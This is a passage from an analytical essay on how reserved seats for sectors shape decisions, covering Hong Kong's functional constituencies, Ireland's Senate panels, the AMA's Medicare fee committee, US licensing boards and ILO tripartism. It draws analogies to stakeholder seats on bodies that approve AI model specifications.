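| IT, now Technology and Innovation | 5,749 | 71 | Organisations | 65 |
| Sports, Performing Arts, Culture and Publication | 2,208 | 259 | Organisations | 193 |
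| Insurance | 144 | 120 | Organisations | 48 |
| Finance | 140 | 112 | Organisations | 42 |

A programmer who works for one of the 71 technology organisations has no vote in the constituency unless the employer appoints them to cast its vote. The member therefore has a much stronger electoral reason to listen to employers than to programmers.

Differences in constituency size also matter when the functional members act together. In 2025 the 19 corporate constituencies had 4 per cent of all functional electors but filled 21 of the 30 functional seats. Education had 39 per cent of the electors but only one seat. The Election Committee has had the same problem. Webb-site's *Getting to 601* calculated that in 2016 groups with 4.6 per cent of the committee's electors chose 602 of its members, enough to choose the chief executive, the head of Hong Kong's government.

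Functional voters also have more power than ordinary voters. In 2004 the average functional vote carried 16 times as much weight as a geographical one. In 2025 there were about 6,500 electors for each functional seat and 207,000 for each geographical seat, so the ratio had doubled to about 32. (Individual functional voters have a geographical vote as well.)

### Seats without a contest

Small electorates often agreed on a candidate before the election. Eleven of the 30 functional seats had only one candidate in 2004, and 14 did in 2008. The real estate and construction seat, created in 1991, was uncontested in its first five elections. The electors may have been happy with their member, or a few large companies may have decided the outcome in advance, so that a challenger had no chance.

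Every seat was contested in 2025. China Daily (2025) counted 161 candidates for the 90 seats. Most functional constituencies had exactly two candidates per seat, and some results were close. In the finance constituency, for example, the winner received 42 votes and the loser 33. But all 161 candidates had passed official vetting, so electors could replace a lazy member more easily than choose an opponent of the government.

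### Counting votes in two groups

Until the 2021 overhaul, a special voting rule made the functional seats more powerful. A government bill needed a simple majority of the members present, but a motion, bill or amendment from an individual member needed separate majorities among the functional members and the geographical members. Loh gives an example from when each group had 30 members. An amendment supported by all 30 geographical members and 14 functional members would fail, even though that was 44 of the 60 legislators.

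Either group could therefore block the other. China Brief reported from seven years of voting records that the main conflicts were over constitutional reform, executive accountability and labour rights, with functional members mostly resisting change. Since 2021 the council has still counted such votes in two groups, but one now consists of the Election Committee's 40 members and the other of all remaining members.

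### What the members did

In a study sponsored by Civic Exchange, Tony Latter, an economist and former central banker, examined the positions individual members took on the main economic issues in council debates from 2000 to 2004. Latter reports in *Narrow minds and values*, published in the South China Morning Post, that the 30 functional members put the interests of their own constituencies first. The party line also mattered to the half who belonged to political parties. Ten of the 30 occasionally made significant contributions that followed neither their sector nor a party.

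Members' requests included a logistics park, a design and fashion hub, a border industrial zone and help for the creative arts. They usually supported one another's requests or at least did not oppose them. So each member could be highly responsive to a sector while the public, which had no part in the arrangement, paid for the results. Latter also noticed that nearly all the seats represented producers. The members for health and education answered to the people who provided those services, not to patients or pupils, and labour members treated people mainly as employees. Consumers, pensioners and environmentalists had almost no representation.

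Latter decided personally which contributions counted as independent, and another reader might have classified them differently. Speeches are also an imperfect measure of influence, because a member can demand a logistics park to please voters without expecting to get one.

In another Civic Exchange study, Rowena Kwok and Chow Chiu Tak examined what members did as well as what they said. They counted questions, motions, amendments, committee attendance and votes on social policy between 1998 and 2004, and followed two pieces of legislation in detail. They found that functional members worked hardest when their own sector's interests were at stake. On other social questions, members who belonged to a party followed its position, and functional members tended to support the government. The study makes Latter's main finding more convincing because it reached similar conclusions about the same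 council by a different method.

For example, before the 2004 election Raymond Ho, the member for engineering, told engineers that, thanks partly to his efforts, the government had committed HK$29 billion a year to infrastructure, about 10 per cent more than before. He said a large demonstration might follow if officials did not act on unemployment in construction. His voters were individual engineers, so this kind of lobbying does not depend on corporate voting. It probably served most people in the sector, but his message gave the rest of Hong Kong little reason to think the projects were good value.

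Electors and workers could also want different things. The member for catering opposed a ban on smoking in restaurants because many restaurant companies disliked it. The ban would have protected waiters and customers from second-hand smoke. Many waiters may also have opposed it, for fear of losing business, but the member's electors did not have to ask them.

Hong Kong legislators swear to serve Hong Kong as a whole, and the Basic Law, its constitution since 1997, gives members from functional constituencies the same duties as other legislators. Defenders of sector lobbying can reply that an engineers' seat has little point if its holder ignores engineers. A body that reserves seats should state whether their holders are meant to serve the public or their sector, because otherwise they will probably follow whoever can remove them.

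### Members who rarely voted

Some functional members did little for anyone. In 2010 the South China Morning Post's *Easy come* analysed a session's voting records and found that four of the six legislators who voted least were functional members who had faced no opponent in 2008. They held the seats for finance, financial services, real estate, and sports and culture. Timothy Fok, the member for sports and culture, attended 61 per cent of meetings, while nearly everyone else attended at least 94 per cent.

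The lack of an opponent may not explain these members' absences, since ten other members also won without a contest in 2008 and were not among the six. The member for finance also chaired a bank, and a prominent banker may be hard to defeat and also too busy to attend meetings. Direct election did not guarantee attendance either. The same analysis found that the League of Social Democrats, a directly elected opposition party, missed 39 per cent of votes, up from 8 per cent the year before.

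Attendance also cannot show whether electors got what they wanted. The banks, for example, may have been content with a member who skipped debates on subjects such as school meals but could telephone senior officials.

People in the arts were less content with Fok. According to artseventsdb.hk (2022), a monitoring group reported that he had not initiated a motion or amendment for ten years and had missed 23 of 52 meetings in 2011. A group of arts practitioners called for a new member and encouraged their colleagues to register as voters. The electorate grew from 2,367 in 2011 to 2,586 in 2012, when Ma Fung-kwok, a former head of the Arts Development Council, won the seat against a visual artist and a solicitor. Dissatisfied people in the sector could at least campaign, partly because some of them could join the electorate. That would be harder now that only 259 organisations can vote.

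### What the voters wanted

Surveys of functional voters can help show whether the members shared their electors' views on bigger questions. Degolyer's *Comparative profiles and attitudes of FC voters versus GC voters* reports the first large one. Interviewers telephoned 1,286 functional voters from all 28 constituencies between May and September 2004, and the study compared them with 3,363 geographical voters. A smaller survey in December asked 400 functional and 800 geographical voters about constitutional reform.

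Functional voters were more in favour than other voters of directly electing the chief executive and the entire legislature, even though they would have lost their privilege. Degolyer suggests that they were more active in civic life and so saw more of the division that the system caused. Yet the functional members of the legislature, as a group, mostly resisted constitutional reform.

Individual members may still have followed their own electors' wishes. If 90,000 teachers want reform and 140 banks do not, a survey of functional voters will find a huge majority for reform, but the teachers' member and the banks' member will cast one vote each, on opposite sides. With electorates so unequal, the members as a group can vote against what most of their voters want even if each member does what their own electors want. Degolyer partly allowed for this by drawing samples in proportion to the constituencies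 and by analysing some results without the teachers, but 400 interviews across 28 constituencies provide very little evidence of what the banks wanted.

The same thing could happen on an AI standards committee that gave one vote each to an association of 80,000 nurses and a club of 70 software companies. The committee would need to decide whether to count people, organisations or kinds of interest before anyone could judge whether its decisions were responsive.

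### "Balanced participation"

Officials in Beijing and Hong Kong have defended the seats as a way to achieve "balanced participation". Qian Qichen, then a Chinese vice-premier, argued in 2002 that functional elections ensured people from different walks of life could take part in politics. When China's parliament considered the Basic Law in 1990, it heard that the political system should look after the interests of different sectors and help the capitalist economy to develop. Business leaders also argued that a fully elected legislature would raise taxes and spend too much on welfare.

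This defence has some merit. Geographical elections might leave out small professions whose work matters to everyone, and they favour people who enjoy street campaigns. Latter criticises the system but accepts that it brought a few capable people into politics who might not have won a geographical seat. Cole also wanted people to have separate representatives for separate purposes, though his plan would have given workers far more power than Hong Kong's system does.

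Deciding what counts as balanced is hard. Hong Kong's 30 functional seats in 2025 did not balance the interests of buyers and sellers. At least 14 belonged to commerce, industry, finance, property and similar businesses, while labour had three. Consumers, pensioners and people who looked after their families at home had none.

In 2005 Rafael Hui, who led a government task force on reform, praised Hong Kong's district councils as a microcosm of the community that showed the spirit of balanced participation, with members who included business people, professionals, trade unionists and housewives. This was unintentionally a good argument for ordinary elections, because voters had directly elected 400 of the 529 councillors by place of residence.

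Civic Exchange proposed a compromise that would keep functional seats for one more election but with much larger electorates. It wanted 14 broad constituencies, including one for people who worked at home caring for their families, with up to 500,000 individual voters in total and no corporate votes. Loh expected that candidates who needed votes from doctors, nurses and hospital employees would have to take a wider view than those who needed only doctors' votes. This is plausible, but Hong Kong has never tested it for a full term.

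### How much the political setting explains

A sceptic could reasonably say that Hong Kong's experience has little to teach a standards body in a democracy, because Hong Kong was a colony when the seats began and is now part of a one-party state. According to Loh, Beijing feared that direct elections would produce "anti-China" legislators and wanted the functional seats as a counterweight. If so, the members who held those seats were doing much of what the seats' designers intended when they resisted the wishes of the public.

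All legislators also had limited powers. They could not introduce bills that affected public spending, the political structure or the operation of the government, and they needed the chief executive's written consent to introduce bills about government policy. Legislators who cannot write laws may have little to do except ask officials for favours. But geographical members worked under the same limits, so the limits alone cannot explain why functional members paid so much more attention to their own sectors.

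Functional seats can also be compared with one another, since they all existed under the same government. Before 2021, the education, legal and accountancy constituencies, where individuals voted, often elected pro-democracy members, while many corporate constituencies returned government supporters unopposed. Professionals and companies differ in other ways, so individual voting may not be the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that an electorate of thousands of individuals could produce independent members even in a system designed to favour the government.

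The professional electorates were mostly unchanged in the 2021 election, but the candidates many professionals had previously supported could not or would not stand. Both candidates for the legal seat and all five for education supported the establishment. Jane Cheung, a reporter for The Standard, compared turnout in seven of the largest functional constituencies. It had ranged from 69 to 84 per cent in 2016, but in 2021 it was about 28 to 32 per cent in education, law, accountancy and medicine, and 18 per cent in social welfare. Turnout was above 50 per cent in all 21 smaller constituencies. Many professionals apparently saw no reason to vote without the candidates they had previously supported, although fear and despair about politics may also have kept them at home.

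Turnout recovered a little in December 2025. *1.3m vote in LegCo election* (2025) reports final turnout of 40.09 per cent for the functional constituencies and 31.9 per cent for the geographical ones. An hour before the polls closed, the Hong Kong government's *Legislative Council General Election voter turnout (2230)* put turnout at 35 per cent in education, 38 per cent in law and 100 per cent in technology. The technology figure is less impressive than it seems because the constituency had only 71 electors, few enough for a candidate to contact each one.

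The authoritarian setting therefore probably explains most of the members' political loyalty and much of the later collapse in turnout, but less of their habit of putting their sector first, which representatives of both engineers and companies shared. Institutions outside dictatorships can also create narrow electorates. An AI company could reserve a seat for "the software industry" on the body that approves its model specification, then let its 71 largest customers choose who fills it.

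### Ireland's vocational panels

Ireland has been a democracy for as long as it has had vocational seats, and those seats have hardly represented vocations. Its 1937 constitution, written when Catholic ideas about vocational representation were popular, created a Senate of 60 members. Forty-three come from five panels: culture and education, agriculture, labour, industry and commerce, and public administration. Candidates must have knowledge and practical experience of their panel's subject.

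However, politicians elect the agricultural and labour panels, not farmers and workers. The voters are about 1,200 members of the incoming lower house, outgoing senators and local councillors, most of whom belong to parties and vote for party colleagues. Professional bodies, unions and charities can nominate candidates, and the law guarantees their nominees some of the seats on each panel. But politicians still choose among the nominees, so an organisation that wants its candidate to win has a good reason to pick a party member.

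The result is a chamber of mostly party politicians, many of whom have lost a seat in the lower house or hope to win one. A senator on the agricultural panel may know a lot about farming, but has to please councillors to keep the seat. Farmers who are unhappy with the senator can only complain to their councillor.

This arrangement gives up responsiveness to the sector, but it has the advantage over Hong Kong's of keeping some responsiveness to the public. The public elects the councillors and lower-house members who vote for Irish senators, so the senators answer indirectly to ordinary voters, whereas Hong Kong's member for insurance answers to 120 organisations. The Irish Senate can also only delay most bills, so an unrepresentative panel does less damage.

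Under the constitution, parliament can make the panels truly vocational by passing a law that lets vocational groups elect some senators directly, in place of the same number from the panels. It has never passed such a law, and its members are among the electors who would lose influence under one.

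## Capture: what happens when professions hold the seats

Researchers could count what Hong Kong's functional members asked for, but could not easily measure how much a sector gained from having a seat. They have a better chance with a committee of American doctors that recommends how much Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, should pay for each service a doctor provides. Medical specialties hold nearly all the committee's seats. If a specialty with allies on the committee gets higher fees, researchers can measure the advantage.

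### Capture, influence and shared outlook

Capture occurs when a body serves those it regulates at the public's expense. In an influential 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation out and shape it for their own benefit. Occupational licensing was one of his examples, because people in a trade can earn more if newcomers struggle to get a licence.

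A profession can influence a body without capturing it. If pharmacists persuade a board to drop a rule that would have led to more dosing errors, the board has done what the profession wanted and the public is better off. The members of a dental board may also all sincerely believe that only dentists should whiten teeth, because they had the same training and have all treated patients whom someone else had injured. Their belief may be mistaken and profitable, although none of them set out to profit from it.

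Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), set a demanding standard of proof for capture. An accuser should show what the public interest required, that the rules moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. People usually disagree about the public interest, and intentions are rarely documented. Bias is easier to show, meaning that a body treats some groups better than others for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. Anyone designing a committee should worry about bias whether or not it is intended.

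### The doctors' fee committee

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, convenes the fee committee, officially the Relative Value Scale Update Committee. *Industry Input in Policymaking* (Chan and Dickstein, 2018) describes a committee with twenty-five seats for medical specialties, of which twenty-one are permanent and four rotate, and three more voting seats for people from outside the specialties. Since 1992, specialties that mainly carry out procedures, such as surgery, have always had slightly more seats than those that mainly examine and advise patients.

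Medicare gives each service points for the doctor's work, the cost of running a practice and liability insurance. It adjusts the points for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, which was about $35.83 in 2014. The doctor's work accounts for about half of the average payment. Because Medicare sets the dollar amount to fit a budget, extra points for one service leave less money for the others.

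To propose a work value, a specialty surveys some of its own members. They compare the service with a familiar one and estimate the time, skill and stress it involves. The specialty presents the results and argues for a value, which needs votes from two-thirds of the committee. If the proposal fails, a smaller group discusses it with the specialty and often lowers the value. The committee only advises Medicare, but Medicare has accepted about 90 per cent of its recommendations.

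### Measuring who is close to whom

Chan and Dickstein obtained the database that members use to prepare for their votes and analysed 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013. They tested whether a specialty got higher values when its interests were close to those of the committee's members.

They measured closeness, which they call affiliation, by comparing the services that specialties perform. If two specialties perform every service in the same proportions, any change in fees affects their incomes by the same percentage. For specialties *s* and *t*, affiliation is

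a(s, t) = −√ Σᵢ (σᵢₛ − σᵢₜ)²

where σᵢₛ is service *i*'s share of everything that specialty *s* does. The highest possible score is zero, for two specialties with identical work. Suppose orthopaedic surgeons spend 50 per cent of their services on office visits, 30 per cent on hand operations and 20 per cent on spinal operations, while hand surgeons divide theirs equally between visits and hand operations. Their score is about −0.28. Pathologists who only examine tissue samples would score about −1.17 with the orthopaedic surgeons. A hand surgeon on the committee therefore has a reason to support orthopaedic surgeons even on spinal operations, which hand surgeons in this example never perform.

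Several specialties can make a proposal together. For each committee member, Chan and Dickstein took the score of the closest proposing specialty, then averaged these scores across the committee.

Well-connected specialties might also do harder work, so simply comparing scores and fees would prove little. Chan and Dickstein therefore compared proposals from the same meeting and adjusted for the mix of specialties that perform each service. The remaining variation was mostly in which specialties happened to propose. As many as a dozen specialties may be eligible to propose a value for a typical service, but 63 per cent of proposals had only one sponsor. Surveys cost money, and a specialty was less likely to join a proposal if the same meeting had another service that it was more likely to propose. Two similar services could therefore have different sponsors for reasons unrelated to how hard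 they were.

They also looked for ways this reasoning could fail. Specialties did not seem to wait for meetings with friendlier members. After the adjustments, services with high and low affiliation had similar patients, and affiliation was unrelated to the value that a service's other characteristics would predict. Specialties might join in when they have a strong case that none of the data captures, but such hidden differences would have to be large to explain the result.

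An increase in affiliation of one standard deviation raised the recommended work value by about 10 per cent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation raised it by 17 per cent. Work is about half of the payment, so a 10 per cent increase in its value would raise the whole fee by about 5 per cent if the other parts stayed the same. The published version, *Industry Input in Policy Making* (Chan and Dickstein, 2019), reports the same 10 per cent effect.

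Chan and Dickstein interpret this as bias, not as better knowledge of allied specialties' work. An impartial committee that knew little about a service would guess too high about as often as too low, so ignorance alone should not lower the average value. Most of the variation also came from changes in who made the proposals, while the members and what they already knew stayed much the same. This is convincing evidence against ignorance, but it does not rule out that surgeons sincerely believe surgery is especially demanding. The study also does not establish the correct fee for any service, so the committee may have overpaid its allies, underpaid everyone else, or both. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study is strong evidence of bias but not complete proof of capture.

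### Who gained and who lost

If every proposal had the same affiliation, about $1.3 billion of Medicare's annual spending would move between specialties, equal to 1.9 per cent of their revenue. The figure would rise to $8.9 billion if private insurers changed their fees in proportion. Emergency medicine would gain the most, with 17 per cent more revenue, because emergency doctors have few allies who bill under the same codes. Infectious disease specialists would lose the most, 5.8 per cent of their revenue.

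These estimates are based on a fixed Medicare budget and a fixed number of each service, so they show money moving between doctors, not from patients to doctors. They do not measure any harm to patients from generous fees, which could encourage unnecessary procedures or draw young doctors away from less profitable fields.

Critics of the committee have long argued that surgeons and other specialists use their majority to underpay primary care. Chan and Dickstein calculated what would happen if each specialty had seats in proportion to its number of doctors. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to four, but its revenue would rise by less than 1 per cent. Internists already benefit from the committee's bias because surgeons bill for the same office visits and also want high prices for them. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Medicare's blame game*,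 Chan says that Medicare's pricing probably disadvantages primary care in several ways, but that the committee's make-up is not one of them.

The number of seats each profession holds is a poor predictor of who will win, because members also vote in favour of outsiders whose interests match their own. A profession with no seat may therefore be better protected than one that has a seat but no allies.

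### The trade-off between bias and information

A government might reasonably accept some bias if it learned more in return. Chan and Dickstein explain how this could happen, using a model with two kinds of information. Others can check hard information but have to take soft information on trust. The average length of an operation in a large survey is hard information, while a surgeon's judgement that one operation is much more difficult than another is soft.

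In the model, the specialty knows the true value of a service, θ, and Medicare does not. The committee hears from the specialty and sets a price, *p*. The three parties' payoffs are

- Medicare: −(θ − p)²
- the committee: −(θ + b_R − p)²
- the specialty: −(θ + b_S − p)² − the cost of any hard evidence

where b_R and b_S are the amounts by which the committee and the specialty would like the price to exceed the true value. Everyone loses more as the price moves further from the one they want, so even the specialty does not want an absurdly high price.

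Suppose an operation is worth $100 and the surgeons want $120. They tell a neutral committee that the operation is very difficult. The committee knows they would be tempted to exaggerate about an $85 operation too, so it discounts what they say and learns only roughly what the operation is worth. If the committee itself wants to pay $115, the surgeons have less reason to exaggerate and the committee has less reason to doubt them. The price ends up about $15 too high, but it reflects differences in difficulty more accurately. Medicare is better off with this committee if a neutral committee's guesses would usually be wrong by much more than $15.

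When all the information is soft, Medicare does best with a committee that fully shares the specialty's bias if that bias is small, and with a neutral committee if it is large. A committee hostile to the specialty is never best, because it adds a bias of its own and makes honest communication even harder.

The case for a neutral committee is stronger when specialties can produce hard evidence. A specialty that cannot persuade a sceptical committee with words alone has a good reason to pay for a proper survey, which it could skip if the committee were sympathetic. The easier it is to produce evidence, the closer the committee's preferences should be to Medicare's own.

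The survey data fit this prediction. When affiliation was one standard deviation higher, each proposing specialty surveyed about 33 per cent fewer doctors and received about 41 per cent fewer responses. After further adjustment for the number of specialties on the proposal, only the difference in doctors surveyed remained statistically significant.

Soft information is harder to observe, so Chan and Dickstein looked at private insurers, who can copy Medicare's prices or ignore them. When a Medicare price changed by 10 per cent, private prices for the same service moved by about 9 per cent if the change followed a committee decision and about 4 per cent if it had another cause. Private insurers also followed decisions on high-affiliation proposals slightly more closely than those on low-affiliation ones, though they seemed to discount the prices a little, as if correcting for the bias. Chan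 and Dickstein conclude that closer ties may have improved the information behind the prices.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence of bias. Many of the price changes that did not come from the committee were not decisions about a service's value. Some came from changes in where patients received treatment, which a private insurer would have little reason to copy. Comparing high- and low-affiliation proposals avoids that problem, but the difference there was small. Private insurers are also imperfect judges of a service's value. One committee member told Chan and Dickstein that insurance administrators informally ask doctors they trust, often friends who perform the procedures, whether a price seems reasonable. Those doctors may share the committee's bias.

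### Whether Medicare still relies on the committee

Medicare has started to correct the committee's recommended values but still accepts most of them. UHMS, a society for diving and hyperbaric medicine, reported that Medicare accepted 90 per cent of them for 2026. For 2027, Medicare proposed to accept 88 per cent, according to the American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). Both figures are close to the historical average.

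The main correction began in 2026. The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) explains that Medicare cut work values by 2.5 per cent for nearly all services not billed by time, on the ground that doctors become more efficient, and will calculate a new adjustment every three years. Healthcare Dive reports that officials also criticised the surveys as subjective, saying that few people respond and that those who do gain by exaggerating how hard their work is, but Medicare kept the surveys. The AMA and other doctors' groups called the cut arbitrary and cited a recent study that found no gain in efficiency.

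The cut addresses only part of what Chan and Dickstein found. It shifts money from procedures towards services billed by time, but two operations that both lose 2.5 per cent keep the same value relative to each other, even if one is valued highly because of ties to committee members.

Medicare may go further. In July 2026 it proposed phasing out old survey data from its practice cost calculations, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm. Diamond and Rowland (2026), in *Trump officials seek public input to overhaul Medicare payment system*, report that officials also asked for alternatives to the billing codes the AMA owns. The Endocrine Society, in its *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Medicare could move away from both the codes and the committee. Some doctors would welcome that. The Society of General Internal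 Medicine (2026), whose members do a lot of primary care, urged Medicare to depend less on its inherited methods and use independent evidence and advice from a wider range of people.

The AMA can also press its case without the committee. In July Medicare proposed to halve the payment for the cheaper service when a doctor bills for an office visit and a procedure on the same day, and the AMA promised to oppose this vigorously. On 4 November 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced a final rule that sets the reduction at 20 per cent. The AMA may not have caused the change, but abolishing a profession's seats would not end its lobbying.

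### Licensing boards

The fee committee gives advice, whereas many American licensing boards make binding rules. They decide who may work as a dentist, hairdresser or accountant, and what people without a licence may not do. Nearly 30 per cent of American workers need a licence. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. For 1,515 boards, or 85 per cent, the law requires a majority of members to hold a licence that the board issues. About 69 per cent of boards must have a majority from a single type of licence-holder.

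Allensworth also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that licence-holders often had more control than the law required. Vacancies were common, mostly in seats for people from outside the profession. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters left one such seat empty for five years. Maine's radiology board should have had four licence-holders among nine members, but vacancies left it with three among four. On California's accountancy board, only the public members seemed to miss meetings. Many boards publish no minutes, so the ones Allensworth read may not be typical, though there is no clear reason to think the others are better run.

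Some public members cannot vote on the most important questions. In South Carolina, the dental board's public member may not vote on licensing examinations, which help determine how many competitors dentists will have. One of the outsiders on Arkansas's acupuncture board has no vote at all, which gives the acupuncturists a voting majority.

Adding a second profession may not help. Colorado has one board for architects, engineers and land surveyors. Allensworth argues that each group is more likely to support the others' restrictions than to resist them, even if those restrictions raise the others' prices and leave clients with less to spend on its own services. The groups meet repeatedly, so each can give support in return for support later. Hong Kong's functional members treated one another's requests in much the same way. An outsider with opposing interests is more useful. A physician on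 a chiropractors' board may well object if chiropractors try to take over physicians' work, although the physician's motive may be just as selfish.

### North Carolina Dental

In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled on a board of this kind in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. The board had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer member. It had tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening, which dentists also sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused it of unlawfully suppressing competition. The board replied that it was a state agency and that competition law does not apply to a state's own policies.

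The court ruled against the board. If a controlling number of a board's members are active in the occupation it regulates, the board is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must be able to change or veto the board's decisions. Even if a board has no immunity, its accusers must still prove that it restrained competition unreasonably.

This rule avoids most of the difficulty of proving capture, because judges can look at who held the seats without deciding what the public interest required or what the dentists intended. Legal scholars had earlier proposed making immunity depend on evidence of capture, but the Supreme Court never adopted that test, and critics considered it unworkable.

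The court did not say what a controlling number is. The FTC favours looking at each case, including whether other members habitually defer to a minority of licence-holders. Allensworth prefers to ask whether the licence-holders could have decided the vote on their own, given who was present and entitled to vote. For example, on a board of four nurses, two physicians and two consumer members with a quorum of five, the nurses are only half of the full board, but if they meet with one physician they can pass any measure. Allensworth's test misses cases where other members quietly defer to the licence-holders, but a state can predict the result and design its boards accordingly.

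States can comply with the ruling by supervising their boards or by changing who sits on them. Supervision makes an official politically responsible for the rules, but it is slow and needs staff, and the courts have been vague about how much is enough. Georgia nevertheless gave its governor the power to review and veto boards' rules. Boards faced more than a dozen lawsuits within about two years of the ruling. In one, a telemedicine company challenged a Texas rule requiring doctors to meet patients in person before treating them.

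### What public members can do

Replacing some professionals with public members would satisfy the court but would not necessarily improve decisions. Allensworth's evidence shows how often public members are missing or have no vote, but it does not compare the decisions of boards with many public members to those of boards with few.

The public members now on boards probably contribute little. The three on Texas's acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired schoolteacher and the president of a construction company, none of whom mentioned any experience of consumer advocacy. People with such backgrounds will naturally tend to believe dentists who tell them that a restriction will protect patients. Allensworth would recruit economists and experienced consumer advocates, pay them properly if necessary, and use state employees where nobody else will serve. An economist could at least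 ask how many patients would go without treatment because a rule had raised its price.

In Chan and Dickstein's seat calculation, moving seats between doctors had little effect, but doctors share many interests. Replacing doctors with consumer advocates could make a bigger difference, because an advocate does not earn more when the price of an office visit rises. However, the model of soft information suggests that doctors might tell the advocates less or exaggerate more.

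Allensworth's findings suggest some simple safeguards. A body could refuse to make decisions while a public seat is vacant, require at least one public member to be present, and give public members a vote on every subject. These rules would prevent a board from bypassing its public members, though they would not improve those members' judgment.

### AI developers and clinicians

Suppose an AI company gave doctors' associations several votes on the part of its model specification that covers medical advice. The doctors would contribute useful soft information, such as which symptoms patients tend to play down and which reassuring phrases they misunderstand. They would also be regulating a competitor. A rule that the model must tell everyone with a persistent cough to see a doctor might save lives, but it would also bring paying patients to doctors, much as the North Carolina board's campaign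 would have brought customers to dentists.

AI developers can produce hard evidence about such a rule more easily than surgeons can show how difficult an operation is. They can run a model on thousands of past cases, with and without the rule, and have independent reviewers count the missed illnesses and unnecessary referrals. In Chan and Dickstein's model, when hard evidence is easier to produce, there is a stronger case for a committee less sympathetic to the people providing the information. The company could therefore let doctors propose and explain rules, but have people with no stake in medical fees judge the results. Tests can't fully settle questions that depend partly on judgement, such as how bluntly a model should discuss a terminal diagnosis, and a sympathetic panel may learn more about those.

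Adding seats for other professions could repeat the problem of Colorado's mixed board. Doctors, lawyers and accountants would each have an interest in rules under which AI tells users to consult a professional, and they could support one another's rules. A patients' group or a clinic for uninsured people might object more readily, because it sees what happens to people who cannot afford a professional.

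Clinicians would have less power over a company than over Medicare if the company kept the final say. They could also limit the company's influence. A developer may want its model to answer every question, because users who get answers come back, while doctors may want it to refuse more often. If both held seats, each would have a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. They could still make a deal that harms the public, for example by limiting good medical advice to an expensive version that only hospitals can buy.

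Developers with seats on an outside body that wrote rules for the whole industry would resemble the medical specialties. They compete for customers, but easier safety tests would save them all money, so giving each company one seat would not make their interests cancel out. The court's rule in *North Carolina Dental* concerns state agencies and would not apply to a company's own committee or to a body that Congress created, but the court's question about who controls the vote is worth asking about either.

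A company could also hire clinicians instead of giving their profession a seat. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to show that an interest group can lose influence when one of its people joins the government. The model concerns the government's capacity to make policy, but a company could benefit similarly if a doctor on its staff made it less dependent on what medical associations chose to tell it. However, an employee might find it harder to object to a profitable product than an association's representative would.

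## Corporatism and reserved seats: workers and other affected groups

The doctors on Medicare's fee committee sit mostly with other doctors, whereas in labour relations, unions often sit opposite the employers who would have to pay for their demands, with government officials as a third party. Political scientists call this corporatism, a system in which the state gives recognised associations, typically of labour and business, a standing role in making policy.

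### What corporatism is

Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974) gave a stricter definition that many later writers adopted. In a fully corporatist system, the state deals with a small number of associations, one for each function in the economy. People in each line of work have to join their association, which has no rivals. The state licenses the associations and sometimes creates them. It gives each one "a deliberate representational monopoly" in its field, and in return gets some control over who leads the association and what it demands.

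A fully corporatist country would have one nurses' federation, which every nurse had to join and which alone spoke for nurses. The opposite is pluralism, in which any number of voluntary groups compete, without a licence, for members and for officials' attention. Schmitter thought no country matched either description exactly, though Brazil and Portugal came close to the corporatist one. A list of 14 countries with broadly corporatist associations included Sweden and Switzerland as well as Franco's Spain and communist Yugoslavia. Corporatism's advocates included popes, fascists, John Maynard Keynes and the guild socialist G. D. H. Cole.

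The definition does not mention a council or parliament of occupations. Schmitter noted that France had an economic and social council without being very corporatist, while Portugal was heavily corporatist but gave its equivalent chamber no decision-making power. A country can therefore grant seats without sharing power, or share power through regular private dealings with a few associations.

Dictatorships and democracies have used corporatism very differently. In what Schmitter called state corporatism, the government sets up the associations. *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) describes how twentieth-century dictatorships used them to pass a ruling party's orders down to the population. In Europe's post-war democracies, people organised more voluntarily, and their associations gained a share in government as long as they accepted that parliament came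 first. The difference matters for any group that needs help to organise. If a government founded an association of chatbot users, chose its leaders and gave it a seat, the users' representative would answer to the government.

### How a three-sided body makes a rule

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency founded in 1919, has one of the oldest procedures for making rules with labour and business. Each member country sends four delegates to its yearly conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, and these delegates are free to vote against the government. A new labour standards treaty, called a convention, usually goes through these steps.

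1. The ILO's governing body, where governments have half the seats and employers and workers a quarter each, puts a subject on the agenda.
2. ILO staff compare national laws and send governments a questionnaire. Governments consult their unions and employers before answering.
3. A conference committee debates the main points. Employers and workers first meet separately to agree on a position, then argue for it mostly through one spokesperson each. The committee weights its votes so that the three groups have equal strength.
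4. Staff turn the committee's conclusions into a draft and collect comments.
5. A year later, a second committee goes through the draft and amends it.
6. The full conference votes. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.
7. Each government decides whether to ratify the convention, which binds only the countries that do.

Most of the bargaining happens in the two committees. Neither employers nor workers can pass anything alone, so each side has to offer something that governments will support. In the final vote, employers and workers each have a quarter of the votes, and either group can block a convention if a little over a sixth of the government delegates join it. Unions therefore have a reason to drop a demand that too many governments would reject, and employers have a reason to accept a mild rule if the alternative is a stricter one.

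Seating opponents together avoids one weakness of Colorado's board for architects, engineers and surveyors, where each profession has little reason to resist the others' restrictions. But opponents can still make a deal at someone else's expense. A steel union and the steel companies could agree on high wages funded by high prices, and everyone who buys a car or a fridge would pay more. Whether they would make such a deal depends largely on how much of the public each side represents.

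### Why broad associations may behave better

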